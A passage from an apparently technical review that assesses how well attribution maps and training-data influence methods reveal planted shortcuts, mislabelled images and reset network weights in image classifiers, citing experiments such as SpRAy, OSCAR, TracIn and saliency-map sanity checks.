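The marker test was particularly favourable to the maps, however. The classifier only had to distinguish automobiles, which had the square, from cats, so an empty corner was strong evidence for "cat". In the hand task, a missing tag is evidence against pre-puberty but doesn't help to choose among the other four classes, so the map should be less likely to mark the empty place. The marker also stayed in one position, whereas Zhou and colleagues let their watermark appear anywhere within a rectangle and found that maps often revealed its absence less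 well than its presence.

The textbook also gives no figure for the normal model on clean images, so Grad-CAM might tend to highlight this corner for some other reason. This seems unlikely, because the normal model's brightest point never fell there on marked images. Still, the test used only one pair of small classifiers, trained on 300 photographs per class.

### Clustering maps

A tester may not know which of thousands of images contain the signal. In 2019 Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) for this case. SpRAy uncovered the photographer's watermark on about 20 per cent of the horse images in the training set.

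The analysis starts with an attribution map for every image of one class, computed with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). LRP passes the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each unit until it reaches the pixels. A program then measures the distance between every pair of maps and groups maps that are close together. A person looks at the images in each group, especially in small groups far from the rest, and decides whether the classifier has a good reason to treat them differently.

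Clustering the maps doesn't require the tester to name a signal in advance. But the distance between maps depends on which pixels are bright, so the method works best for a signal that stays in one place. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) argues that if a watermark can appear in any of four corners, the clustering is likely to produce a separate group for each corner instead of a single watermark group.

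Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, tested the approach on a skin cancer classifier. In some of the melanoma pictures, they planted a black circle around the lesion, like the view through a microscope. The collection also has real artefacts, including rulers beside some of the lesions. They analysed only the melanoma class so that the groups would not simply reproduce the classes.

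Clustering the pixel maps produced a group of pictures with the planted circle, which is always in the same position. The pictures with rulers were scattered among the others. Pahde and colleagues then clustered relevance scores from a late layer of the network. For each learned pattern, they kept only the highest score anywhere in the picture, which discards the pattern's position. This version found both the circle and the rulers.

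Pahde and colleagues also planted a general increase in brightness in X-rays of enlarged hearts. SpRAy detected this easily, but a search for unusual units inside the network did not show it clearly. That search also had trouble with a planted timestamp on pictures of the digestive tract. They suggest that a dominant signal may not appear as an outlier because the classifier normally relies on it for that class. In such cases, they recommend looking at the typical explanations for a class as well as the exceptions.

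The evidence for clustering consists largely of plots in which known artefacts form visible groups. These plots don't show how many harmless groups a tester would have to examine for each faulty one. Pahde and colleagues stress that an unusual group may reflect a valid but rare medical feature, and that experts have to decide. Clustering therefore reduces the number of pictures a person must look at, but the person still has to recognise the fault. It also can't help a tester whose images are all clean, unless the missing signal leaves its own pattern in the maps.

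### Averaging maps over named parts of the picture

Segment Attribution Tables, the method of *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, avoid the problem of position by grouping pixels according to what they show. A segmentation program marks the parts of each picture, such as mane, eyes or hooves. For a part $i$ with mask $M_i$, which is 1 inside the part and 0 elsewhere, the method takes the average score of the attribution map $A$:

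$$\bar a_i = \frac{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\, A_{x,y}}{\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}}$$

It then takes the absolute value of this average and ranks the parts of each picture. Positive and negative scores within a part cancel before the ranking, so a part with a consistent effect ranks above one with mixed signs. Finally, it averages the scores or ranks over many pictures. In one table for the horse and zebra classifiers, the watermark averaged 0.0135, the mane 0.0051 and the hooves 0.0013. The watermark was in a random corner, but this did not matter because every copy had the same name.

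The watermark became clearly visible in the tables once about 15 per cent of the zebra training images contained it. The classifier's accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share passed 25 per cent, so between those two levels an accuracy test would have shown little sign of the shortcut.

This result does not show that the method can find an unknown signal, because the experimenters put "watermark" on the list of parts themselves, and all the pictures used for the tables contained a watermark. For their ordinary ImageNet classes, they asked ChatGPT to suggest typical parts and then edited the lists. A list of the parts of a zebra would probably not include a watermark. Letting the segmentation program choose the parts by itself might solve this problem, but the experimenters did not try this in the watermark test.

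Backgrounds are a more promising case, because a tester may well list them without suspecting anything. The same paper applies the tables to photographs in which each action has a typical setting, such as rock walls for climbing and water for diving. It compares a classifier trained on these photographs with a less biased one also trained on photographs of the actions in other settings. The person ranked first in only one of the six tables (three actions for each classifier). In the less biased classifier, the person ranked higher and the importance of rock, water and sea generally fell.

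A tester could notice that "rock" ranks high without having expected it. She would still have to decide how much weight on the background is too much, which is easier here than usual because she can compare the classifier with a less biased one. The table has no row for signals that aren't parts of the picture, such as a blur or a change in brightness.

### Comparing region rankings across three models

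Some signals are hard to name because people can't see them. For instance, a network can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, which clinicians generally can't do reliably. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method for checking whether a classifier uses such an attribute as a shortcut.

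OSCAR compares three models: the classifier under test, a baseline trained for the same task on data in which the attribute is roughly balanced, and a model trained to predict the attribute. The procedure divides every test picture into the same regions, such as the squares of a grid, and computes each model's attribution maps. For each model, it ranks the regions of each picture by their average score, then takes each region's median rank over all the pictures to produce one list of region ranks.

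If the tested classifier relies on the attribute, its list should resemble the attribute model's list more than the shared task can explain. OSCAR measures this with a partial correlation. It first removes from both lists whatever the baseline's list predicts, then correlates the remainders. In terms of the ordinary correlations $r$ between the tested model $T$, the attribute model $S$ and the baseline $B$, the result is

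$$\rho_{TS\cdot B} = \frac{r_{TS} - r_{TB}\,r_{SB}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{TB}^2)(1 - r_{SB}^2)}}$$

Suppose $T$ and $S$ each have a correlation of 0.5 with the baseline. If their correlation with each other is 0.25, their partial correlation is zero, because their resemblance to the baseline accounts for all of that 0.25. If their correlation with each other is 0.80, their partial correlation is $0.55/0.75$, or about 0.73.

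Achara and colleagues planted the shortcut by choosing which images to train on. For recognising blond hair, the training set had 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. They built a similar link between sex and fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and between sex and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for the faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for the X-rays and 0.89 for the brain scans.

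The method might give high values even without a shortcut, so Achara and colleagues weakened the shortcut by adding more and more images from the rare groups. The partial correlation fell towards zero for the X-rays and became negative for the faces, while accuracy on the worst-served group rose. This check is useful, and the cause-for-concern scores lack a similar baseline.

For one network trained on faces, they also used the results to reduce the influence of the regions that contributed most to the suspicious correlation and increase the influence of the regions tied to the task. Accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy rose from 21 to 75 per cent. When they moved the same weights to the wrong places, it stayed at 21 per cent on average. This is good evidence that, for this network, the method had found regions that mattered to the shortcut. For the X-rays, one network improved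 only from 26 to 30 per cent and the other became slightly worse.

OSCAR can locate a signal that the tester can't see, but she has to know which attribute to suspect. She needs labels for it and enough data to train the two additional models. The pictures must also line up, so that a given region shows roughly the same part of the face or body in each. The method wouldn't help the engineer with the knee X-rays unless she thought to record which images had a tag.

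### A dark edge in leopard pictures

Maps have occasionally exposed a flaw that nobody had planted. *Seeing Why* (Tongloy and Jomtarak, 2026) describes image classifiers for quantum and optical hardware. Their mathematical form is unusually simple, so the difference between each class probability and its value for an uninformative input splits exactly into contributions from the encoded picture. Their maps therefore avoid the approximation errors that affect maps of ordinary networks, though the credit could also be divided in other ways.

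In the maps of one simulated classifier, the evidence for "leopard" ran along the top edge of the picture. The leopard photographs turned out to have a dark top row, with an average brightness of 50, compared with 88 one row lower and 150 for the top row in other classes. For leopards, a median of 89 per cent of the net evidence lay in a border two pixels wide that covered 23 per cent of the picture.

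When Tongloy and Jomtarak then blanked the border, the classifier's accuracy on leopards fell to 10 per cent, and its overall accuracy fell from 62 to 47 per cent. They trimmed 4 per cent from each side of every picture and retrained the classifier, adding random crops. The border's median share of the evidence for leopards dropped to 17 per cent, less than its share of the picture's area.

This was a real success for the maps, because the researchers found the signal without knowing about it beforehand. Conditions were favourable, though, since the pictures they inspected contained the dark edge, always in the same place. They found it in the test pictures and used those same pictures to choose the trim, so they treat their later accuracy figures as exploratory. The training pictures supported the finding independently, with a median of 98 per cent of the leopard evidence in the border.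 The map showed them where to look, and the blanking then confirmed that the classifier depended on the border.

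## Mislabelled training images

A wrong label doesn't change the image, so the attribution map has no tag or background to mark. If a training set labels a photograph of a dog as "bird", a developer would want its map to look odd enough to make her check the label. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2020 and found that the maps looked much the same whether the label was right or wrong.

### Flipping one label in ten

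They used the same small network as in the sky-and-bamboo experiment and their photographs of birds and dogs without the pasted backgrounds. With correct labels, the network reached 94 per cent accuracy on test images. They then flipped the labels of 860 of the 8,600 training images (10 per cent) and trained the network again. Test accuracy fell to 88 per cent.

For the images with flipped labels, they compared the maps from a network trained with the correct labels and one trained with the wrong labels. The structural similarity (SSIM) between the two maps ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 across the methods they tested. They concluded that the methods "might be ineffective for identifying mislabelled examples". In their user study, participants rejected a mislabelled model, but mostly because of its predictions.

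Their caution is reasonable. As with the cause-for-concern scores, there is no baseline from two networks trained on the same labels, so even the score of 0.73 may not be due to the wrong label. A developer with only the faulty network would see what looks like an ordinary map of a dog.

### How a recorded label reaches the map

This result is unsurprising because an attribution map depends on the trained network, the image and the class to be explained. The recorded label can affect the map only through the network's weights, which training fits to all 8,600 labels together.

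Random label flips hardly change the general rule that the network should learn from the data. If $q$ is the probability that a picture shows a bird, Zhou and colleagues' relabelling formula with $r = 0.9$ gives $p = 0.1 + 0.8q$ as the probability that its recorded label is "bird". Since $p$ is above 0.5 exactly when $q$ is, the best general rule still sorts every picture the same way. The gradient of $p$ is 0.8 times the gradient of $q$, so every pixel's score shrinks by a fifth. Rescaling each map to run from 0 to 1, as Adebayo and colleagues did before computing SSIM, removes this difference. A network that learned only the general rule would therefore have the same rescaled gradient map with or without the flips.

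Real networks can also memorise individual labels. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) suggest in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* that a network may then rely on a detail unique to one picture, such as a lighting artefact or sensor noise. A good attribution map might highlight that detail.

But the gradient map loses the most obvious difference, which is that the network now gives the opposite answer. The bird-and-dog network has a single output, the probability $p$ of "bird", and the probability of "dog" is $1 - p$. Adebayo and colleagues take the absolute value of the gradient, so

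$$\left|\frac{\partial (1-p)}{\partial x}\right| = \left|-\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right| = \left|\frac{\partial p}{\partial x}\right|$$

If three pixels have derivatives of 0.3, −0.1 and 0 for "bird", they have −0.3, 0.1 and 0 for "dog", and the map shows the absolute values, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, in both cases. Squaring the scores or taking their variance also removes the sign. Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP keep it, so the signs in their maps could reverse if the class being explained stays the same. A reviewer of the study by Adebayo and colleagues asked which class the maps explained when the prediction was wrong. The answer matters for these three methods because they keep the sign.

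Another reviewer argued that a developer who wants to know why a network misclassifies an image should explain the loss instead of the output. The loss does contain the recorded label. For this kind of network, however, a gradient map of the loss would add little. Let $s$ be the network's score before it becomes a probability, and let $y$ be 1 for a recorded "bird" and 0 for a recorded "dog". With the usual cross-entropy loss,

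$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = (p - y)\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}$$

With two classes, the label affects the gradient of the loss only through the factor $p - y$, which is the same for every pixel. If the network gives a photograph a 95 per cent probability of "bird", the factor is −0.05 when the recorded label is "bird" and 0.95 when it is "dog". The wrong label makes the map 19 times as strong and reverses its sign, but the pattern stays the same. The developer could compute $p - y$ without a map. With three or more classes, the gradient of the loss combines the gradients of several scores, so a wrong label can also change the pattern.

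### How many wrong labels the network memorised

The training accuracy gives some idea of how much the network memorised. It is given as 93.2 per cent in the main text of the 2020 paper and 94.2 per cent in the appendix. Training software normally measures accuracy against the recorded labels, which here include the flipped ones. If Adebayo and colleagues did the same, the network must have reproduced some of the wrong labels, because a network that always predicted the true animal would disagree with every flipped label and score exactly 90 per cent.

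At 93.2 per cent accuracy, the network disagreed with about 585 of the 8,600 labels. Even if all 585 were among the 860 flipped labels, it still reproduced the other 275, or 32 per cent of those flipped. At 94.2 per cent accuracy, it reproduced at least 361, or 42 per cent. The accuracy doesn't set a maximum, since the network could have reproduced all the flipped labels and made its errors on correctly labelled images.

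If Adebayo and colleagues instead measured accuracy against the true labels, the network reproduced at most 68 per cent of the flipped labels at 93.2 per cent accuracy, and at most 58 per cent at 94.2 per cent accuracy.

The network may have learned the wrong label for only some of the flipped images. Where it did not and still recognised the dog, a faithful map should look like the normal one, so the high SSIM does not indicate a flaw in the attribution method. A better experiment would compare the maps only for images where the network predicts the wrong label.

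### When every label in a class is wrong

Mislabelling affects attribution maps more when more of the labels are wrong. An earlier paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), shuffled all the training labels, so the network could not learn a general rule. A method whose maps change in that test may still fail to reveal a few wrong labels, because the network can learn the general rule when only 10 per cent of the labels are flipped.

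In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) mislabelled one whole class. They trained one network to detect trains and buses, and another on data in which cars, vans and trucks replaced the trains and buses. They chose such an extreme fault because it was likely to show in the attribution maps. Participants with machine learning experience then had to choose which network would classify a picture correctly.

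Without maps, they were right 67.8 per cent of the time. With SmoothGrad maps, they were right 80.0 per cent of the time when only the practice examples had maps, but 48.9 per cent when the questions had them too. The corresponding figures for Grad-CAM were 68.6 and 66.7 per cent. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study was small, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

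### Ranking images by self-influence

Other methods use the recorded label directly. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. An example's self-influence is its effect on its own loss. For an example $z$, consisting of a picture and its label, its size is

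$$\mathrm{SI}(z) = \nabla_\theta \ell(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z)$$

where the gradients are with respect to the weights and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Self-influence is high if the model would fit the example's label much worse without that example. A correctly labelled dog has thousands of other dogs to support its label, whereas a dog labelled "bird" has little support besides itself.

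Koh and Liang flipped 10 per cent of the "spam" labels at random in a set of 4,147 emails. Checking the emails with the highest self-influence first uncovered the flipped labels faster than checking those with the highest training loss, and much faster than checking at random.

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, replace the matrix with a record of training. Their method, TracIn, uses copies of the weights $w_i$ saved at intervals, together with the step size $\eta_i$ at each point:

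$$\mathrm{SI}(z) = \sum_i \eta_i \,\big\lVert \nabla_w \ell(w_i, z) \big\rVert^2$$

For a network with a single output, the squared gradient contains the factor $(p - y)^2$, where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is the label, coded as 0 or 1. If the network gives "bird" a probability of 95 per cent, this factor is 0.0025 for the label "bird" and 0.9025 for the label "dog". The wrong label makes the image's score at that point in training 361 times as high.

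The saved copies help when a network eventually memorises its wrong labels. Pruthi and colleagues mislabelled 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, giving each affected image the wrong class to which a network trained on correct labels gave the highest probability. A network trained on the resulting labels matched 99.6 per cent of them, so it reproduced at least 96 per cent of the wrong ones. The first fifth of TracIn's ranking still contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. The same portion of the influence-function ranking contained less than half, though the experimenters applied influence functions only to the network's last layer because going further would have taken too much computation.

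Adebayo and colleagues also used self-influence on their mislabelled birds and dogs. For 50 examples, they had to check an average of 11 per cent of the training set. If this is the average position of a flipped image in the ranking, the result is much closer to perfect than to random. A perfect ranking would put the 860 flipped images first, giving them an average position of about 430, which is 5 per cent of 8,600. A random ranking would give them an average position of 50 per cent.

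The paper gives a standard error of 5.9 percentage points, which can't be right because 50 positions that average 11 per cent can have a standard error of at most about 4.5 points. The figure may be the standard deviation, in which case the average is fairly precise. Adebayo and colleagues call the method promising but want much more testing.

### How reliable the rankings are

Researchers still use this test to compare methods that trace predictions to training data. *f-INE* (2025), a method designed to allow for randomness in training, performed about as well as TracIn when 20 per cent of the images in a set of handwritten digits were mislabelled. It did 3.8 per cent better than influence functions on average.

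*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) repeated the self-influence test on 50 versions of a network, using training sets of only 150 and 500 images. The share of wrong labels found near the top of the ranking varied widely between versions, so a developer with a small dataset and a single trained network could get a ranking that places few of the wrong labels near the top.

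Influence functions can also rank unusual images above mislabelled ones. In *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026), the ten training images that contributed most to one digit's misclassification all had flipped labels. For a misclassified chest X-ray, only three of the ten did, and the others included scans with odd patterns or artefacts. These are single examples, but they fit a known tendency for mislabelled and atypical images to dominate influence rankings. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* considers this a drawback because it makes the rankings less useful for explaining a particular prediction. The same tendency helps in finding label errors, as long as there aren't too many odd but correctly labelled images.

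### Scores with and without the label

In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show how much the recorded label contributes. They trained a network on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images, 20 per cent of them mislabelled, and set aside 5,000 images with verified labels. They ranked the training images by how much each one seemed to harm the network's behaviour on the verified images, measured by the loss, the raw score of the correct class, or the difference between that score and the highest score of any other class.

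| Method and measure of behaviour | Uses the recorded label | Wrong labels among the top 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 20% |
| Similarity of the network's internal features | No | 22% |
| TracIn, loss | Yes | 54% |
| TracIn, score of the correct class | Yes | 83% |
| Influence functions, loss | Yes | 65% |
| Influence functions, lead over the strongest rival | Yes | 78% |

The similarity score compares images only by their features and does barely better than chance. An ordinary attribution map also doesn't use the recorded label.

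TracIn's results also depend on the choice of measure. Li, Zhao and colleagues removed the 10 per cent of images that TracIn ranked highest and retrained the network. Test accuracy rose by 3.2 percentage points when TracIn used the score of the correct class, but by only 1.1 when it used the loss. Accuracy fell when they removed images at random. Even the best ranking left most of the wrong labels in place, since the 4,500 images removed included only about 3,700 of the 9,000 mislabelled ones. The method also needs a verified set, which many developers don't have.

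### Loss, confidence and training history

Some detectors need only the network's outputs and the recorded labels. Li, Zheng and colleagues compared eleven of these and other detectors on medical images and ordinary photographs. Their own method starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. It counts the entropy as positive if the predicted class matches the recorded label and as negative if it doesn't, then adds up the values over all $T$ rounds of training:

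$$\mathrm{SEI}(x, y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sigma_t \Big(-\sum_{k} p_k^{(t)} \log p_k^{(t)}\Big), \qquad \sigma_t = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the prediction is } y \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 have an entropy of about 0.90. The image gains 0.90 in that round if its label is the first class and loses 0.90 if it isn't. A difficult but correctly labelled image may start with negative values and recover later, while a mislabelled one tends to stay negative. Oddly, a confident prediction that contradicts the label subtracts less than a hesitant one, because confident predictions have low entropy.

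The method sets its threshold by planting its own mislabelled images. Before training, it assigns a random group of images to a made-up class. After training, it flags every image that scores below that group's average.

The next table lists F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged images that are mislabelled with the share of mislabelled images that the detector flags. Ten per cent of the skin and prostate images have planted label errors, mostly between classes that a network tends to confuse. The chest X-rays and photographs have real label errors. For the X-rays, the correct label is the majority vote of five radiologists.

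| Detector | Skin lesions | Prostate tissue | Chest X-rays | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss (Gaussian mixture) | 31 | 54 | 70 | 64 |
| Confidence (confident learning) | 38 | 52 | 69 | 68 |
| Margin over the course of training | 43 | 61 | 80 | 75 |
| Signed entropy over the course of training | 48 | 73 | 84 | 81 |

The two detectors that follow all of training do better than the two simpler ones on every dataset. When Li, Zheng and colleagues used signed entropy from the final round alone, the F1 score for skin lesions dropped from 48 to 36. By then the network may have memorised many wrong labels, so that its predictions match them. Even the best score on skin lesions, 48, is modest. If precision and recall were equal, about half of the flagged images would be correctly labelled and about half of the errors would be missed.

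Removing the sign from the entropy removes the comparison with the recorded label. This lowered the score for skin lesions to 35, still well above the 18 that a detector would get by flagging every image, so a wrong label does leave some trace in the network's uncertainty. An attribution map could in principle contain a similar trace, perhaps in its overall strength, but this would be a weak substitute for comparing the prediction with the label.

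### The lack of newer tests with maps

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the label-flipping experiment with ordinary attribution maps. The closest recent work is *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, which makes maps of the training images instead of the test image. It first scores how similarly a training image $z$ and a test image $z'$ pull on the network's weights:

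$$S(z, z') = \cos\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z),\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z')\big)$$

A negative score means learning from the training image makes the network worse on the test image. The method then takes the gradient of this score with respect to the training image's pixels. The loss depends on the recorded label, so the label directly affects the map, unlike in the 2020 experiment.

To check these maps, the experimenters kept only the highest-scoring 10 per cent of a helpful training image's pixels and trained the network for one more step on the result. The loss on the test image fell by 0.156 on average, compared with 0.083 when they kept random pixels.

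For a mislabelled training image, such a map might show which part of the picture contributed to the network's error. The paper demonstrates this on a sheep that the network classified as a dog, and on the planted patch in the sheep and cow images. The method remains untested for finding wrong labels. The developer would also need a test image that the network misclassifies, and the similarity score would already have ranked the harmful training images before she looked at a map.

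## Reset weights and shifted test inputs

A classifier can also fail after a sound training run. A programming error may reset some of its weights, or a hospital may send it X-rays unlike those it was trained on. To test attribution maps on either fault, experimenters take one image $x$, compute its map $E_f(x)$ from a sound classifier $f$ and its map $E_g(x)$ from a wrong or damaged classifier $g$, and measure how similar the two maps are, usually by SSIM or rank correlation.

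A developer who sees only the second map gets no warning from it if the two maps hardly differ. She may get none even if they do differ, because she has no sound map to compare it with.

### Resetting a network from the top down

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced the test in 2018. Its main experiment used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The experimenters replaced the output layer's weights with random numbers and computed the maps, then reset the next block down as well, and continued until no learned weights remained. In a second version, they reset one layer at a time and left the others intact.

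Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially, but Guided Backpropagation maps did not change at all, however much of the network the experimenters reset. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) confirmed that this result was partly due to a bug in the 2018 code, which had kept the maps identical when the early layers changed. In the paper's own experiments, the maps still ignored the later layers, those nearest the output.

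Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several resets, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The cause is the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$ in the method's formula, which copies the picture into the map. Suppose a share $p$ of a digit's pixels are white, the rest are black, and the gradients are pure noise. Two such maps agree that every black pixel scores zero, and the rank correlation of their absolute scores is

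$$\frac{3(1-p)}{3(1-p) + p^2}$$

For $p = 0.2$ this is 0.98, although neither map contains any information about a classifier. With signs included, the correlation is zero.

The 2018 paper compares such maps with the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a classifier. The two look very similar, so a plausible outline is poor evidence that a map depends on the classifier.

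A companion check used networks trained on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the top-down resets on VGG-16, another ImageNet network, with more attribution methods. Six methods produced attributions that barely changed when the higher layers were reset: Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution, Deep Taylor Decomposition, PatternNet, PatternAttribution and one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). All six change the rules of the backward pass.

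### One ReLU unit under Guided Backpropagation

The next table uses the example of a ReLU unit that responds to a vertical edge. It shows what the unit passes down towards the pixels, depending on its input from the picture and the value arriving from the layers above.

| Input from the picture | Value from above | Gradient passes down | Guided Backpropagation passes down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
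| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Resetting the layers above changes the second column. If the value there goes from 3 to −3, the gradient reverses the edge's sign, while Guided Backpropagation, which never subtracts a pattern, drops the edge.

A map adds up the contributions of many units. In a network with one hidden layer, let $w_i$ be the weights through which unit $i$ sees the pixels, and $v_i$ the value arriving from above. The two maps are

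$$R_{\text{grad}} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0]\; v_i\, w_i, \qquad R_{\text{guided}} = \sum_i \mathbf{1}[w_i \cdot x > 0]\; \max(v_i, 0)\, w_i$$

If the $v_i$ are random with an average of zero, the terms of the first sum tend to cancel, but those of the second don't, because no coefficient is negative and every $w_i$ in the sum matches the picture to some degree. With enough random units, the parts of the $w_i$ that don't match the picture average out, and the second sum is approximately a copy of $x$.

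Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) proved this in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* for random weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction, extending a 2018 proof by Nie and colleagues for normally distributed weights. The theorem covers networks with a single hidden layer, and the evidence for deep networks comes mainly from experiments.

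### Why some maps ignore the higher layers

Sixt and colleagues proved a related result for Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation and a common form of LRP. In these methods, each unit divides its score among the units below in proportion to their positive contributions. The division at layer $l$ is a matrix $Z_l^+$ without negative entries, and the map is the product

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_n^+\, r$$

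where $r$ holds the scores arriving from the top.

Take layers of two units each. The first unit always sends 70 per cent of its score to the first unit below and 30 per cent to the second, and the second unit sends 40 and 60 per cent. The matrices for one layer and for four layers are

$$Z = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.4 \\ 0.3 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Z^4 \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.575 & 0.567 \\ 0.425 & 0.433 \end{pmatrix}$$

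If the top of the network gives the whole score to the first unit, the map after four layers is (0.575, 0.425). If it gives the whole score to the second, the map is (0.567, 0.433). After ten layers, the two maps differ by about six millionths. Each multiplication mixes the columns in positive proportions, so they draw closer together until they all point in one direction $c$. The product is then a rank-1 matrix, $c\gamma^\top$, and for any scores $r$,

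$$c\,\gamma^\top r = \lambda c$$

The higher layers can change only the number $\lambda$, which sets the overall strength, and rescaling the map for display removes that too.

The theorem concerns an infinite chain of matrices that converges to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Real networks are finite, and convolutional layers mix more slowly because each unit connects to a small area. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured the effect by sending pairs of random score vectors down through trained networks. For nearly all the modified methods, the results reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. On VGG-16, LRP produced almost identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" from the same picture. DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative scores influence each other on the way down, was the only modified method that passed.

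Guided Backpropagation fails for a different reason, since its extra ReLU makes the backward pass non-linear. Adebayo and colleagues cite the rank-1 proof for the modified methods as a group, but the proof doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation.

A map that ignores the higher layers may still show what the lower layers detect. It can mark a hospital tag, but it can't show whether the tag raises or lowers the score for a class. This is consistent with Guided Backpropagation's high false alarm scores.

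### Whether the choice of task decides the result

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, accept that a useful map must depend on the classifier, but argue that the 2018 experiments don't test this fairly. In a picture that contains only a handwritten digit, a random network may respond most to the digit, and a trained network should too. Their maps would then be alike even if the attribution method worked perfectly.

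In the language of causal inference, the task $T$ is a confounder, because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the experimenters use. Yona and Greenfeld's remedy is to compare maps across several tasks in which the same image could occur:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, P(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S$ is the map, $M_t$ is a network trained on task $t$, and $M'$ is a random network. The 2018 test uses only natural tasks, where the difference may be small for a reason other than the one the test is meant to detect.

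They then built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's map. In one, a network had to tell whole digits from digits with the bottom half missing. In another, each picture contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and separate networks learned to name the digit or the shape. A third placed two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation maps now differed between trained and random networks, and in the tasks with two objects the maps marked the relevant one.

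These experiments refute the claim that the method's maps never depend on training. They are weaker evidence that the maps depend on the higher layers, because a trained network and a random one differ in every layer. A network that learns to ignore baboons may already suppress their patterns in its lower layers, where the change can affect Guided Backpropagation's maps. The evidence also consists only of example maps, without similarity scores. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude, rightly it seems, that if both the gradient and Guided Backpropagation pass a careful version of the test, it gives no reason to prefer either.

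### Noise and what a reset leaves intact

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that uncorrelated noise gives SSIM scores close to the minimum. An attribution method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore do extremely well on this test. Gradient maps are noisy, so part of their apparent success may come from noise rather than from the reset weights.

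Binder and colleagues also argue that a top-down reset leaves much of the network intact. If the remaining lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map must keep that pixel dark. Skip connections preserve even more of the original computation because they carry values past a layer unchanged. Resetting one layer of a ResNet-34 left its class scores clearly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful map should also have stayed similar.

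Strong responses also tend to stay influential. Their theorem covers two equally large groups of units connected to a new unit by random weights, with one group at least five times as active as the other. When the more active group's contribution is positive, the less active group has at most about a 6 per cent chance of contributing more. The map will therefore probably stay bright wherever the lower layers responded strongly.

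Their practical evidence is that two kinds of test conflict. When they replaced the highest-scoring parts of 1,000 photographs with blurred patches, the parts chosen by Guided Backpropagation and several LRP variants mattered more to the output than those chosen by the gradient or Integrated Gradients. Kavak and Wachinger's near-zero correlations for Guided Backpropagation don't contradict this, since a method that traces outlines can find important patches without scoring them in the right proportions.

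Preprocessing also affects the test results. Sundararajan and Taly showed in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the cascading test if the experimenters keep the signs of its scores. Binder and colleagues, who recount this finding, recommend using the test only to decide whether a reset affects a map at all, and never to rank the methods that pass.

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes changes meant to repair the test. The first version resets the network from the bottom up and averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. The averaging raised the SSIM of the gradient methods, as expected from the noise argument. But the largest gap between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging removes explains only about a tenth of the gap.

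Their second version compares no pair of maps. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the scores, which is high when they spread over many values, before and after a full reset:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

where $e$ and $\hat e$ are the maps before and after. A rise from 2 to 3 gives 0.5. A method that always returns noise gets about zero, so noise no longer earns a good score. No attribution method did best across all four combinations of network and dataset, and Hedström and colleagues conclude that all of them underperform.

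### Where the dispute stands

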